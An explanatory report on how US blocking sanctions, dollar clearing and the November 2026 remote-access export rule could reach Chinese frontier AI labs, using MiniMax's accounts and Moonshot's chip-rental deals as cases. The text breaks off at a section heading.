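# What a frontier AI developer depends on that blocking sanctions can reach

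## What does a blocking designation forbid, and what does an AI lab need?

Under blocking sanctions, the US government freezes a named foreign party's property within American reach and forbids US persons to deal with that party. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these sanctions. The usual targets have long been terrorists, drug traffickers, arms suppliers and hostile governments. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that build artificial intelligence.

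Some of those companies are frontier AI developers, or labs, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A lab needs chips (owned or rented), software, engineers, investors and a way to pay for everything. Some of these come from American suppliers, some come from elsewhere but involve a payment through an American bank, and some have no American connection. What a lab would lose from a designation (being officially named as a sanctioned party) depends largely on how its needs divide among those three groups.

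### How blocking works

As soon as a party is designated, anyone in the United States, and any US person elsewhere, who holds its property must freeze it. OFAC defines property broadly to include bank balances, shares, debts, goods, land, contracts, and any future or contingent interest in them. The blocked party keeps its title but cannot withdraw, sell or transfer anything without a licence. The holder must report what it has frozen within ten business days. For example, a US shipping company that finds a blocked party's parcel in its depot must keep the parcel and may not send it back.

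US persons must also stop dealing with the blocked party, wherever it is. US persons include US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American company's foreign-incorporated subsidiary is usually not a US person, though a few sanctions programmes, including the one on Iran, cover such subsidiaries too. The locally incorporated Singapore arm of an American cloud company might therefore be legally free to serve a blocked lab, but its parent, its American managers and its American bank are not, so it would find this hard to do if it were run from head office.

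OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also blocks any entity that blocked parties together own by half or more, directly or indirectly, even if the entity is not on a sanctions list. A blocked lab therefore could not continue operating through a majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai.

Unlike a US person, a Malaysian data-centre operator has no general duty under US law to drop a blocked customer. But it may not cause a US person to break the rules, or conspire to do so, and it is liable even if the US person doesn't know that anything is wrong. The most common case, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *U.S. Enforcement Agencies Highlight Non-U.S. Persons' Obligations to Comply With U.S. Sanctions* (2024), is a foreign company routing a forbidden payment through the US financial system, where an American bank processes it. If the Malaysian operator invoices the lab in dollars, it probably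 runs this risk, because banks usually settle dollar payments through accounts held in the United States. It need not run the risk if it invoices in yuan. The penalties can be large. Treasury's $508 million settlement with British American Tobacco, a British company, was at the time its largest with any firm outside the financial sector. In their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice also warned foreign companies that they could face criminal prosecution.

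Secondary sanctions go further. They are penalties the US threatens to impose on non-US parties for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the dealings have no US connection, such as dollars, a US bank or US staff. A foreign bank might lose its accounts in New York, for example. Not every designation carries this risk. OFAC marks many of the entries that do with the words "Secondary sanctions risk", as it did for Los Tigüerones, a criminal group in Ecuador and Peru, in *Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Counter Terrorism Designation* (2026). This risk may matter more to a Chinese lab than anything else in its entry, since most of its suppliers and banks are not American.

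Licences permit some of what a designation forbids. A general licence permits a class of transactions for everyone who meets its conditions, with no application needed. A specific licence permits one applicant to carry out a particular transaction or series of transactions, and OFAC decides case by case. Many designations come with a general licence for winding down, which gives the blocked party's partners a fixed time to end their contracts, though the length varies. *General License GG* (2026), issued under the Iran programme, allowed 30 days for ending business with an entity called Karnakis and Karnakis, and required that any money owed to a blocked person go into a blocked account. A wind-down licence therefore lets partners end their contracts in an orderly way, but it does little to provide the blocked party with cash, and nobody may use it to place new orders.

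### The October 2026 designations

On October 19, 2026, the United States blocked five Chinese entities over the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. This is the closest precedent for blocking a frontier AI lab, though none of the five is one.

The case began with Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who, according to the Justice Department, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of company material on the chips and systems used in AI computing. Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023 and took it to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture firm that runs a startup incubator and gave the company seed money in return for a stake. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts each of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August, according to EconoTimes's *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence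 that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood.

The State Department named Zhisuan for engaging in or benefiting from the theft and MiraclePlus for supporting it. It named the other three only for their ownership or control ties to MiraclePlus, according to *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (IANS, 2026). Two are investment funds that MiraclePlus manages, and one of those funds wholly owns the third. Nobody has shown that MiraclePlus itself took any of Google's material. An early investor can evidently be blocked for what a founder stole, and other backers of Chinese AI companies will have noticed.

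The legal basis was Congress's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023). The Act requires the President to identify foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. The Act also covers those who gave significant support to the theft, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. The President must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company, but may waive them in the national interest. The Act expires in January 2030.

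For the two MiraclePlus funds, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) gives five restrictions:

- Their property is blocked, and all transactions with them are forbidden, apart from importing goods.
- US financial institutions may not lend either fund more than $10 million in any 12 months. The Act excepts loans for the relief of human suffering.
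- Foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction are forbidden if the fund has any interest in them.
- The same goes for transfers and payments through banks.
- US persons may not invest in, or buy significant amounts of, the fund's shares or debt.

The other four sanctions add almost nothing to the blocking. Once US persons may not deal with a fund at all, a $10 million ceiling on loans and a ban on buying its shares have no further effect. The other four were most likely included because the statute requires five. The State Department chose the same five in February 2026, when it first used the Act, against a Russian broker of hacking tools called Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The narrower restrictions would begin to matter if a later administration lifted only the blocking.

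The exception for goods comes from the Act, in which Congress withheld the power to sanction imports of goods. It would help a maker of phones or robots, but a lab would gain little from it, because access to models is a service and the Act's definition of a good excludes technical data.

OFAC issued two general licences the same day. General License 1 is titled "Transactions Authorized Pursuant to the Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations", which suggests that it carries over existing permissions from an older programme. General License 2 allows the winding down of business with MiraclePlus, its three related entities and companies in which they hold a majority, until 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on January 19, 2027. This wind-down period is three months, compared with 30 days in the Iranian case and none for Zhisuan. Having three months rather than none would make a considerable difference to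 a lab with long cloud contracts and American shareholders.

OFAC put the October entities on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List rather than the SDN List, the Treasury's main public list of blocked persons and organisations. This is a little confusing, because OFAC's own guidance describes the other lists as holding parties under non-blocking sanctions. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, went on both lists because the Treasury also designated it under an executive order on malicious cyber activity, as King & Spalding explained in *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). A bank that screens its customers only against the SDN List would therefore catch Operation Zero but miss the Chinese funds. The funds' entries also carry no warning of secondary sanctions, so a Chinese or Gulf bank that serves them in its own currency faces a much lower risk of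 US sanctions than one that serves a designated terrorist group.

China's commerce ministry called the action "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Blocking and the Entity List

Blocking and the Entity List work differently, though people often call both "blacklisting". The Entity List is a Commerce Department export control. Suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, before they send controlled goods to a listed party, but the listing does not freeze any property. Congress made the two separate options in the 2022 Act.

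| | Blocking | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | US persons may not supply anything without a licence | Suppliers, foreign ones included, need a licence for items under US export rules |
| Payments | US banks must freeze or refuse them | No general ban |
| Services | US persons may provide none without a licence | Mostly untouched, unless controlled goods, software or technology change hands |
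| Investment | US persons may not invest | No ban |
| Employment | US persons may not work for the party | US persons may take the job, but may need a licence to share controlled technology |

Blocking restricts far more of what a US person can do than the Entity List does. But the Entity List can reach further for chips, because US export rules apply to the product itself, wherever it is sold. A Taiwanese or Malaysian company that resells an American-designed processor to a listed lab needs a licence even if no American takes part in the sale. If the lab were blocked but not listed, blocking might not prohibit that sale as long as the payment avoided US banks. (General export controls on advanced chips would still apply to a buyer in China, whichever list it was on.) A government that wanted to cut off both the chips and the money would use both measures.

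Other rules fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column. A Commerce rule in force since November 2026 requires licences for some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A separate Treasury programme restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology. On instructions from Congress, the department has proposed an update to the programme, announced in *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act*. A Chinese lab can therefore lose some American capital and some rented chips without being on either list.

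### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Treasury had blocked any Chinese frontier lab, although Russia's Sberbank, which builds its own large models, has been blocked since 2022. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run, for signs of theft from American companies. "We have the ability to sanction them," he said (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Days earlier the Beijing startup Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that SiliconANGLE judged to match the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House technology official Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs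 of a more capable one. The alleged source was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). China rejected the charge of theft and said that its AI industry had advanced independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence of distillation was lacking. In 2025 a US interagency committee approved DeepSeek, the lab whose cheap model startled the industry that January, for the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The committee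 also approved the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but as of June 2026 the administration had held the listings back for fear of a quarrel with Beijing (The Next Web, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

The 2022 Act may not cover distillation. It applies to trade secrets as federal criminal law defines them, which means the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Google's internal documents qualify easily. A commercial model's answers are harder to describe as secret, since the company sells them to almost anyone who opens an account. The government could argue that a lab which uses false accounts to extract a model's abilities in bulk is taking something the seller did try to protect. It would not have to win that argument in court before blocking the company, because the President makes the finding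 and the company has to contest it afterwards. The executive order used against Operation Zero might offer another route. The law seems less of an obstacle than diplomacy, judging by DeepSeek's case.

### What a lab has and what it must keep buying

A lab needs five things: money, compute, software, capital and people. Money here means the ability to pay and be paid. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models, on chips the lab owns or uses remotely in someone else's data centre. Software includes the tools that program the chips, office subscriptions and paid access to other companies' models. Capital comes from investors and lenders. The people include a fairly small number who know how to run a large training effort.

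For each of these needs, a lab has some things already (stocks) and must keep renewing others (flows), and blocking affects the two very differently. The day after a designation, a lab can still use chips installed outside Beijing, as well as its trained models, downloaded code, collected data and yuan in a Chinese bank. US persons can't freeze these assets because they don't hold them. The exposed stocks are those in the United States or held by a US person, such as a dollar balance in New York, servers in a rented hall in Virginia, or files stored only in an American company's cloud.

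Flows are more vulnerable, and some would stop within hours. An American cloud provider would close the lab's account, and an American model company would cut off access if it had not already. US citizens on the staff would have to resign unless a licence gave them time. Other losses would take longer to show. A lab that raised money last month may not need investors again for a year, and it keeps the cash it has already received from an American fund if the money is in a bank abroad. The fund cannot sell its shares in the lab without a licence.

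However, a lab's existing chips fail and become outdated, and a model that leads in one year may be ordinary in the next. A lab living on what it already owns might look unharmed for some months and then fall behind, so a designation's early effects are a poor guide to its later ones.

A lab that expects to be blocked can secure some of what it needs in advance, while that is still lawful. It can buy hardware early where export rules allow, copy its files out of American clouds and move its dollars into another currency. Chinese labs have had a public threat to prepare for since July 2026.

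## How much of a lab's money passes through dollars and US banks?

A blocked lab could not send or receive dollars through an American bank, and it is hard to move large sums in dollars any other way. The published accounts of MiniMax, a Shanghai lab that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, suggest this would disrupt its income more than its spending. A designation in 2025 would have cut off at least a fifth of MiniMax's revenue, and probably more than half. But it buys much of its computing power from Alibaba, a Chinese company that can take payment in yuan.

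### One payment from Beijing to Malaysia

Suppose that a lab in Beijing owes $10 million to a data centre in Malaysia, which bills in dollars. Neither company is American, and nor are their banks. The payment still goes through the United States, because foreign banks keep most of the dollars they use for payments in accounts at US banks, called correspondent accounts. Settling payments through these accounts is known as dollar clearing, and it normally takes four steps:

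1. The lab instructs its bank in Beijing, which takes $10 million from the lab's dollar account.
2. The Beijing bank sends an order to its correspondent in New York, which takes the same amount from the Beijing bank's account there.
3. The New York bank pays the US bank where the Malaysian bank keeps its dollars.
4. That US bank credits the Malaysian bank, which credits the data centre.

If both foreign banks use the same correspondent, step 3 is just an entry in that correspondent's books. Otherwise the money usually crosses Fedwire or CHIPS, which together carry trillions of dollars a day, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The Federal Reserve runs Fedwire and settles each payment separately by moving money between banks' accounts at the Fed. CHIPS is private and run by The Clearing House. The operator's *CHIPS* says the system settles payments continuously through the day and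 needs much less cash than settling each one in full, largely because it offsets payments against each other. CHIPS handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025 (Payments Dive, 2026).

The lab's payment would stop at step 2, when the New York bank compares the names in the order with OFAC's lists, finds the lab and has to freeze the money. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, explains that the money goes into a separate interest-bearing account. It stays there until OFAC removes the lab from its list or licenses the release, or the government ends the sanctions programme. Once a US bank has received the order, the Beijing bank can't cancel it unless OFAC agrees. The lab would lose the use of $10 million and still owe the data centre that amount. In practice, the Beijing bank would probably refuse the order at step 1, since it knows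 who its customer is.

A US bank has to reject a payment rather than freeze it when the law forbids the transaction but no blocked party has an interest in the money. FFIEC gives the example of a transfer between two companies for trade in Sudan, under an earlier sanctions programme. The bank declines to process the payment and must report it to OFAC, under a rule that CustomsMobile reproduces. Rejection is far milder than freezing because the sender keeps the money. The MiraclePlus funds would presumably be rejected rather than frozen if Washington lifted only the blocking.

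SWIFT, which people often confuse with these settlement systems, is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, such as payment instructions, but doesn't hold or move money. Banks can use it to arrange a yuan payment that never passes through the United States. A dollar payment arranged without SWIFT would still have to be settled somewhere, most likely in New York. SWIFT follows European law, so a US designation doesn't disconnect anyone from it, and a lab isn't a SWIFT member in any case.

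### Why US law covers a payment between foreigners

The American banks that handle the payment between the two ends are US persons, and by processing it they provide a service to the blocked lab. Abely and Anderson (2026) argue that the US government has thereby essentially prohibited any use of the dollar with sanctioned parties except in cash. The rule against causing a US person to break sanctions then covers the foreign companies and banks at either end of the payment.

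Between 2005 and 2009, the London branch of Mashreqbank, a Dubai bank, sent 1,760 dollar payments from the accounts of Sudanese banks through US institutions while the United States had an embargo on Sudan. Shearman & Sterling, a law firm, recounts that Mashreqbank left blank an optional field in the SWIFT messages that would have identified the Sudanese bank, so the US banks had no easy way to spot the payments. *OFAC Mashreqbank psc*, a legal commentary, calls the theory of liability fairly standard: the foreign bank "caused" American banks to commit the violation by routing the payments through New York.

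US banks also have to look beyond the names in a payment message. One settled with OFAC over a transfer of about $29 million in which a blocked oil company in Cyprus had an interest, according to Mondaq's *Financial Institution Settles OFAC Charges for Ukraine Sanctions Violations*. Lawyers had sent the bank conflicting statements about whether the company still had a stake in the fuel or the money, and OFAC faulted the bank for not investigating. A bank that remembers this case will be wary of an unfamiliar trading company that suddenly starts paying for AI servers. Banks may also refuse some lawful payments because checking them costs more than the fee.

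Some dollar payments don't pass through New York. If the lab and the data centre both had dollar accounts at one Hong Kong bank, the bank could move the money on its own books. Hong Kong also has a local system for settling dollar payments, with HSBC as the settlement bank. But HSBC, like most banks big enough to serve both customers, has a large American business that it is unlikely to risk for one lab.

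### MiniMax's income

*Financial Information*, a chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus, reports revenue of $53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. Of this, 26.9% came from mainland China, 24.3% from Singapore, 20.4% from the United States and 28.4% from the rest of the world. If the United States designated MiniMax, the company would lose the American share, $10.9 million, because US customers could no longer buy from it.

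MiniMax's loss of its remaining foreign revenue would depend on who collects it. Subscriptions and in-app purchases brought in $26.8 million, about half of the total. MiniMax reported nearly 1.8 million paying users, who spent an average of $15 each. Most users abroad probably pay through Apple's or Google's app store or with a Visa or Mastercard. All four companies are American, so they would have to stop collecting money for MiniMax, even from users in Brazil.

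MiniMax also paid $2.4 million in commission to outside distribution channels. App stores generally keep 15% to 30% of each sale, so they may have handled $8 million to $16 million of MiniMax's sales. This estimate is rough because some of the commission may have gone to Chinese app stores, which often charge more.

Advertising brought in another $11.2 million. MiniMax sells its advertising space through a mediation platform, a service that offers an app's space to several advertising networks at once. Much of the Singapore revenue is probably advertising money, because it rose from about $1,000 in 2023 to $11.5 million in 2024, the year MiniMax first reported advertising income. If an American company owns or runs the platform, or if American advertisers buy the space, a designation could reach this money too, even if the accounts record it as Singaporean.

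The other $15.4 million came mainly from businesses and developers that pay to use MiniMax's models in their own software. These customers are easier to keep because there were only about 2,500 of them, and a company in Germany or India can pay an invoice by bank transfer in its own currency.

Between 20% and 73% of revenue was therefore exposed in 2025. The figure was probably in the upper half of that range, because consumer products made up most of the company's sales and most customer payments came from abroad.

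The exposure has since shrunk as a share of revenue. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, of which 39.2% came from mainland China. Sales to businesses and developers grew from 29% of revenue to 63%. MiniMax no longer reports American revenue separately, but if the United States still accounted for 28% of foreign sales, as in 2025, American customers paid about $20 million in those six months.

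### MiniMax's cash and its bills

MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than two and a half times its revenue, and covered the gap mainly with money from investors. It had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, and in July it raised about $2 billion more, in Hong Kong dollars. Losing every foreign customer for six months would have cost it $71 million in sales, equal to about 5% of the cash and similar assets it held at the end of June.

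The cash may be the larger exposure. MiniMax holds its cash mainly in US dollars, yuan and Hong Kong dollars, but does not publish the proportions. A US bank would have to freeze any of the dollars it held. A Hong Kong bank would have no general duty under US law to freeze them, but it could not send them to another bank through New York. It could perhaps exchange them for yuan or Hong Kong dollars, if it was willing to keep the lab as a customer.

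Most of MiniMax's spending goes on computing power, and its best-documented supplier is Alibaba's cloud business. MiniMax bought $75.9 million of cloud services from Alibaba in 2025 and almost as much again in the first half of 2026, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). The company asked its shareholders to raise the 2026 limit on these purchases from $115 million to $300 million, with a vote due in September. MiniMax reports in dollars, so these figures are little evidence of the currency it pays in. Both companies operate in mainland China and could settle in yuan without involving any US person.

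Alibaba also owns about 11% of MiniMax, which gives it a reason to keep supplying the lab. But Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, and it has American investors and customers. It might drop a blocked lab to protect those ties even if the law let it continue. Refusing dealings that the law still permits, for fear of penalties or cost, is called over-compliance. Much of a designation's potential effect on a lab's spending depends on over-compliance.

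The table sorts MiniMax's main flows by how a designation would reach them.

| Flow | Size | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to US customers | $10.9m (Jan–Sep 2025) | Reachable |
| Consumer sales elsewhere, through US app stores and card networks | Not published | Reachable |
| Sales to foreign businesses in other currencies | Not published | Only through over-compliance |
| Sales in mainland China | $45.7m (Jan–Jun 2026) | Out of reach, apart from sales through Apple |
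| Cloud services from Alibaba | $75.6m (Jan–Jun 2026) | Only through over-compliance, if paid in yuan |
| Dollar cash | Part of $1.32bn (June 2026) | Reachable in a US bank, or when it moves through one |
| Bank loans, mostly in yuan | $133.6m (June 2026) | Out of reach if the lender is Chinese and has little US business |

At the end of June, MiniMax owed suppliers $170.1 million, normally due within 30 to 90 days. If it owed some of this in dollars and sanctions stopped it from paying in dollars, it would start to miss payments within about three months unless the suppliers agreed to take another currency.

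MiniMax is only one company, and its business is unusually international. A lab with mainly Chinese customers would lose less income, and a lab that rents most of its computing power abroad would have more trouble paying its bills.

### Paying in yuan

The Beijing lab could instead pay the Malaysian data centre in yuan. China built its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) to settle such payments, which need no American bank. At the end of March 2026, CIPS had 1,791 member institutions, of which 194 were direct participants with their own accounts in the system, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). The others go through a direct participant, and many still use SWIFT for messages.

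CIPS is much smaller than the dollar systems. In 2024 it handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion), or nearly $100 billion per working day. That is about a twentieth of CHIPS's daily volume in 2025, but still far more than any lab needs. A $10 million payment would be about 0.01% of CIPS's daily volume.

Finding a supplier that wants yuan is harder. The data centre pays its staff and its electricity bill in ringgit, and it probably bought its servers with dollars. It may also have borrowed dollars from banks on terms that forbid it to deal with sanctioned parties. It can exchange the yuan, but China restricts the movement of its currency across the border, and banks often convert one smaller currency into another through the dollar, which can involve a US bank again. Yuan would be much more useful to a supplier that sells mostly to Chinese customers and also buys from China.

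### What happened to Russia's payments to China

US sanctions can reach trade that avoids the dollar, as Russia's experience shows. By late 2023 Russia and China already did most of their trade in yuan and roubles. That December President Biden signed an order under which foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry could lose their correspondent accounts in the United States or have their property blocked. In June 2024 the Treasury extended the threat to business with nearly everyone blocked under its main Russia programme, including large banks such as Sberbank.

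The US had made similar threats over Iran. Federal regulations on Iran (eCFR) let the Treasury set strict conditions on a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or forbid American banks to maintain them. Losing these accounts would severely harm a large Chinese bank, because it would lose its normal means of making dollar payments for all its customers, and its Russian business was worth very little by comparison.

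In early 2024 Chinese banks began to delay or return payments from Russia, including payments in yuan for ordinary civilian goods. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Russian importers turned to middlemen in third countries and to small regional banks, and press reports put the middlemen's fees at several per cent of each payment. A 5% fee would add $500,000 to the lab's $10 million bill.

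But trade recovered, and Chinese exports to Russia were slightly higher in 2024 as a whole than in 2023. It's hard to say how much of the drop in spring was due to the banks, since Russian demand for Chinese cars and machinery had been exceptionally high the year before. The threat did not stop payments, but it made them slower and more expensive without the US having to cut off any large Chinese bank.

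How far this applies to a lab depends on whether its entry carries a warning of secondary sanctions. The MiraclePlus funds' entries have no such warning. If a lab's entry had one, the large state banks would probably become cautious, although Beijing might press them harder to serve a leading AI company than it pressed them to serve Russian importers.

### Small banks and stablecoins

A small bank with no American business has no correspondent account to lose. The US cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks, but Kunlun kept handling much of China's trade with Iran. It reportedly stopped taking Iranian payments for a time in 2018, when the US restored its sanctions on Iran. One likely reason is that its owner, a state oil company, had much more to lose abroad than the bank did. Small banks also attract attention once they start doing business with sanctioned countries.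 In July 2025 the European Union put two rural banks in north-eastern China on its sanctions list over their business with Russia.

A lab might be easier for a small bank to serve than Russia's many importers were, because it makes large payments to few suppliers. In the first nine months of 2025, five suppliers received 62.5% of MiniMax's spending on purchases. One willing bank could handle most of that spending if the suppliers' banks accepted its transfers, but it would be little help in collecting $15 each from nearly two million users around the world.

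Stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, can move without a bank. About $300 billion of them were in circulation in late 2025, so the market could absorb a $10 million payment. But Circle and Tether, the issuers of the two largest, can freeze tokens remotely. Circle is an American company and must freeze tokens held by a blocked party. Tether, based in El Salvador, has frozen tokens held by parties on the SDN List as a matter of policy since December 2023. In March 2025 it froze about $28 million held at Garantex, a blocked Russian exchange, which then suspended its services.

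Another obstacle is that China has treated cryptocurrency trading as illegal since 2021. Russian companies have also used A7A5, a rouble-backed token issued in Kyrgyzstan. It has carried transfers worth tens of billions of dollars, and the US blocked its issuer in August 2025. A Chinese lab could pay with a similar yuan-backed token only if the data centre accepted it and could exchange it for money that its own staff and suppliers would take.

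## Could a blocked lab still rent advanced computing power?

A blocked lab could probably keep renting from Chinese cloud companies. American ones would have to stop serving it almost at once, and many foreign data centres would have good reasons to do the same. For Chinese labs, though, the United States has already restricted much of this market without sanctions. Under a Commerce Department export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data centre abroad generally needs a licence to rent Chinese labs more than the equivalent of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Blocking a Chinese lab would mainly cut off the rentals this rule still allows.

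### Moonshot's contracts abroad

Nvidia cannot legally sell its Blackwell chips to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese lab could lawfully use them in another country over a network (remote access). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a CNBC report that Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab that released Kimi K3, was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips. Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference (running a finished model for its users) and was also looking for capacity to train new models. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted that US law did not then stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

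The request was large by European standards. A site in Munich that Deutsche Telekom, Nvidia and others developed has nearly 10,000 Blackwell chips, according to GTAI's *Giant Data Center Up and Running in Munich* (2026).

The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in mid-November, the same week the US announced the export rule. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, $150 million would rent about 4,300 chips for one year, or 1,400 for three.

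Losing computing power abroad could also slow Moonshot's releases. The company has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If the time between releases depended only on computing power, and Moonshot got half of its supply abroad, losing that half would double the gap to a year. But the gap also depends on data, staff and how many chips the lab sets aside for paying users, so the real delay could be shorter or longer.

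The reports of the European talks and the cancelled Indonesian deal cite unnamed sources. The Indonesian deal ended because of an export rule, and the US has not blocked Moonshot. Its case is still relevant because blocking could cut a lab off from some of the same computing providers.

### The export rule of November 2026

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company that had lawfully bought Nvidia chips could therefore rent them to a Beijing lab that was not allowed to buy them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, the bureau's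 enforcement staff began to list the countries where Chinese companies used chips this way, although the practice was still legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attaches a condition to the chips and does not declare the rental itself an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule also covers indirect access, so renting through a reseller does not avoid the requirement, and it covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on a Chinese lab. The bureau will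 decide on licences case by case.

"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings.

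Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a threat that will worry any operator hoping to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 90 days apply only to existing services, which may be why Moonshot gave up the Indonesian deal so quickly.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Chips for companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, provided that Commerce receives monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a separate licence to rent thousands of the chips to Moonshot. Commercial recommender systems, such as those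 that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt from the limit on remote access. That may help ByteDance or Alibaba, but it does not help a lab that trains language models.

The Treasury Department, which administers blocking sanctions, directed and wrote the rule on remote access with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This was unusual enough that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on it in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

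### How many chips the limit allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. It takes 758 of these chips to exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

Blackwell chips are faster, so the limit allows fewer of them. Nvidia lists the B200, a common Blackwell model, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That works out to 36,000 TPP, though this is not an official rating. At that figure, a data centre could provide up to 333 B200s without a licence. Moonshot's European request for 8,000 would come to 288 million TPP, or 24 times the limit. Even if each Blackwell chip counted only as much as an H100, the request would be more than ten times the limit.

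A lab can still do useful work with 757 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same job would take about five months on 757 H100s. But leading models in late 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did, and few labs could wait that long for each attempt.

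The limit probably hinders training more than inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so they usually have to be close together. Inference is easier to divide, because different machines can answer different users. In principle, Moonshot could replace the 8,000 chips with one small contract at each of 25 unconnected data centres. However, spreading users' requests across those sites would mean balancing workloads between them, and the bureau might decide that this makes them linked.

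It is also unclear how much of the limit one lab could use. The bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a limit on what a data centre provides to "companies" from the countries concerned. If the limit covers all such customers together, a data centre that already rents 600 H100s to Tencent would have room for only 157 more. The bureau is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and may clarify this.

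### What blocking would add

The table compares the export rule with a blocking designation for each kind of landlord.

| Landlord | Export rule | Blocking | How fast blocking would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud companies | Licence needed above the limit in data centres abroad | No service at all without a licence | Hours or days, unless OFAC allows time to wind down |
| Foreign data centres with American chips | Licence needed above the limit | No general ban, but no dollar payments through US banks and no help from US persons | Probably weeks, as bills fall due and lenders ask questions |
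| Chinese clouds in China | Sellers already need a licence to send the chips | No general ban | Perhaps never, if the lab pays in yuan |

#### American clouds

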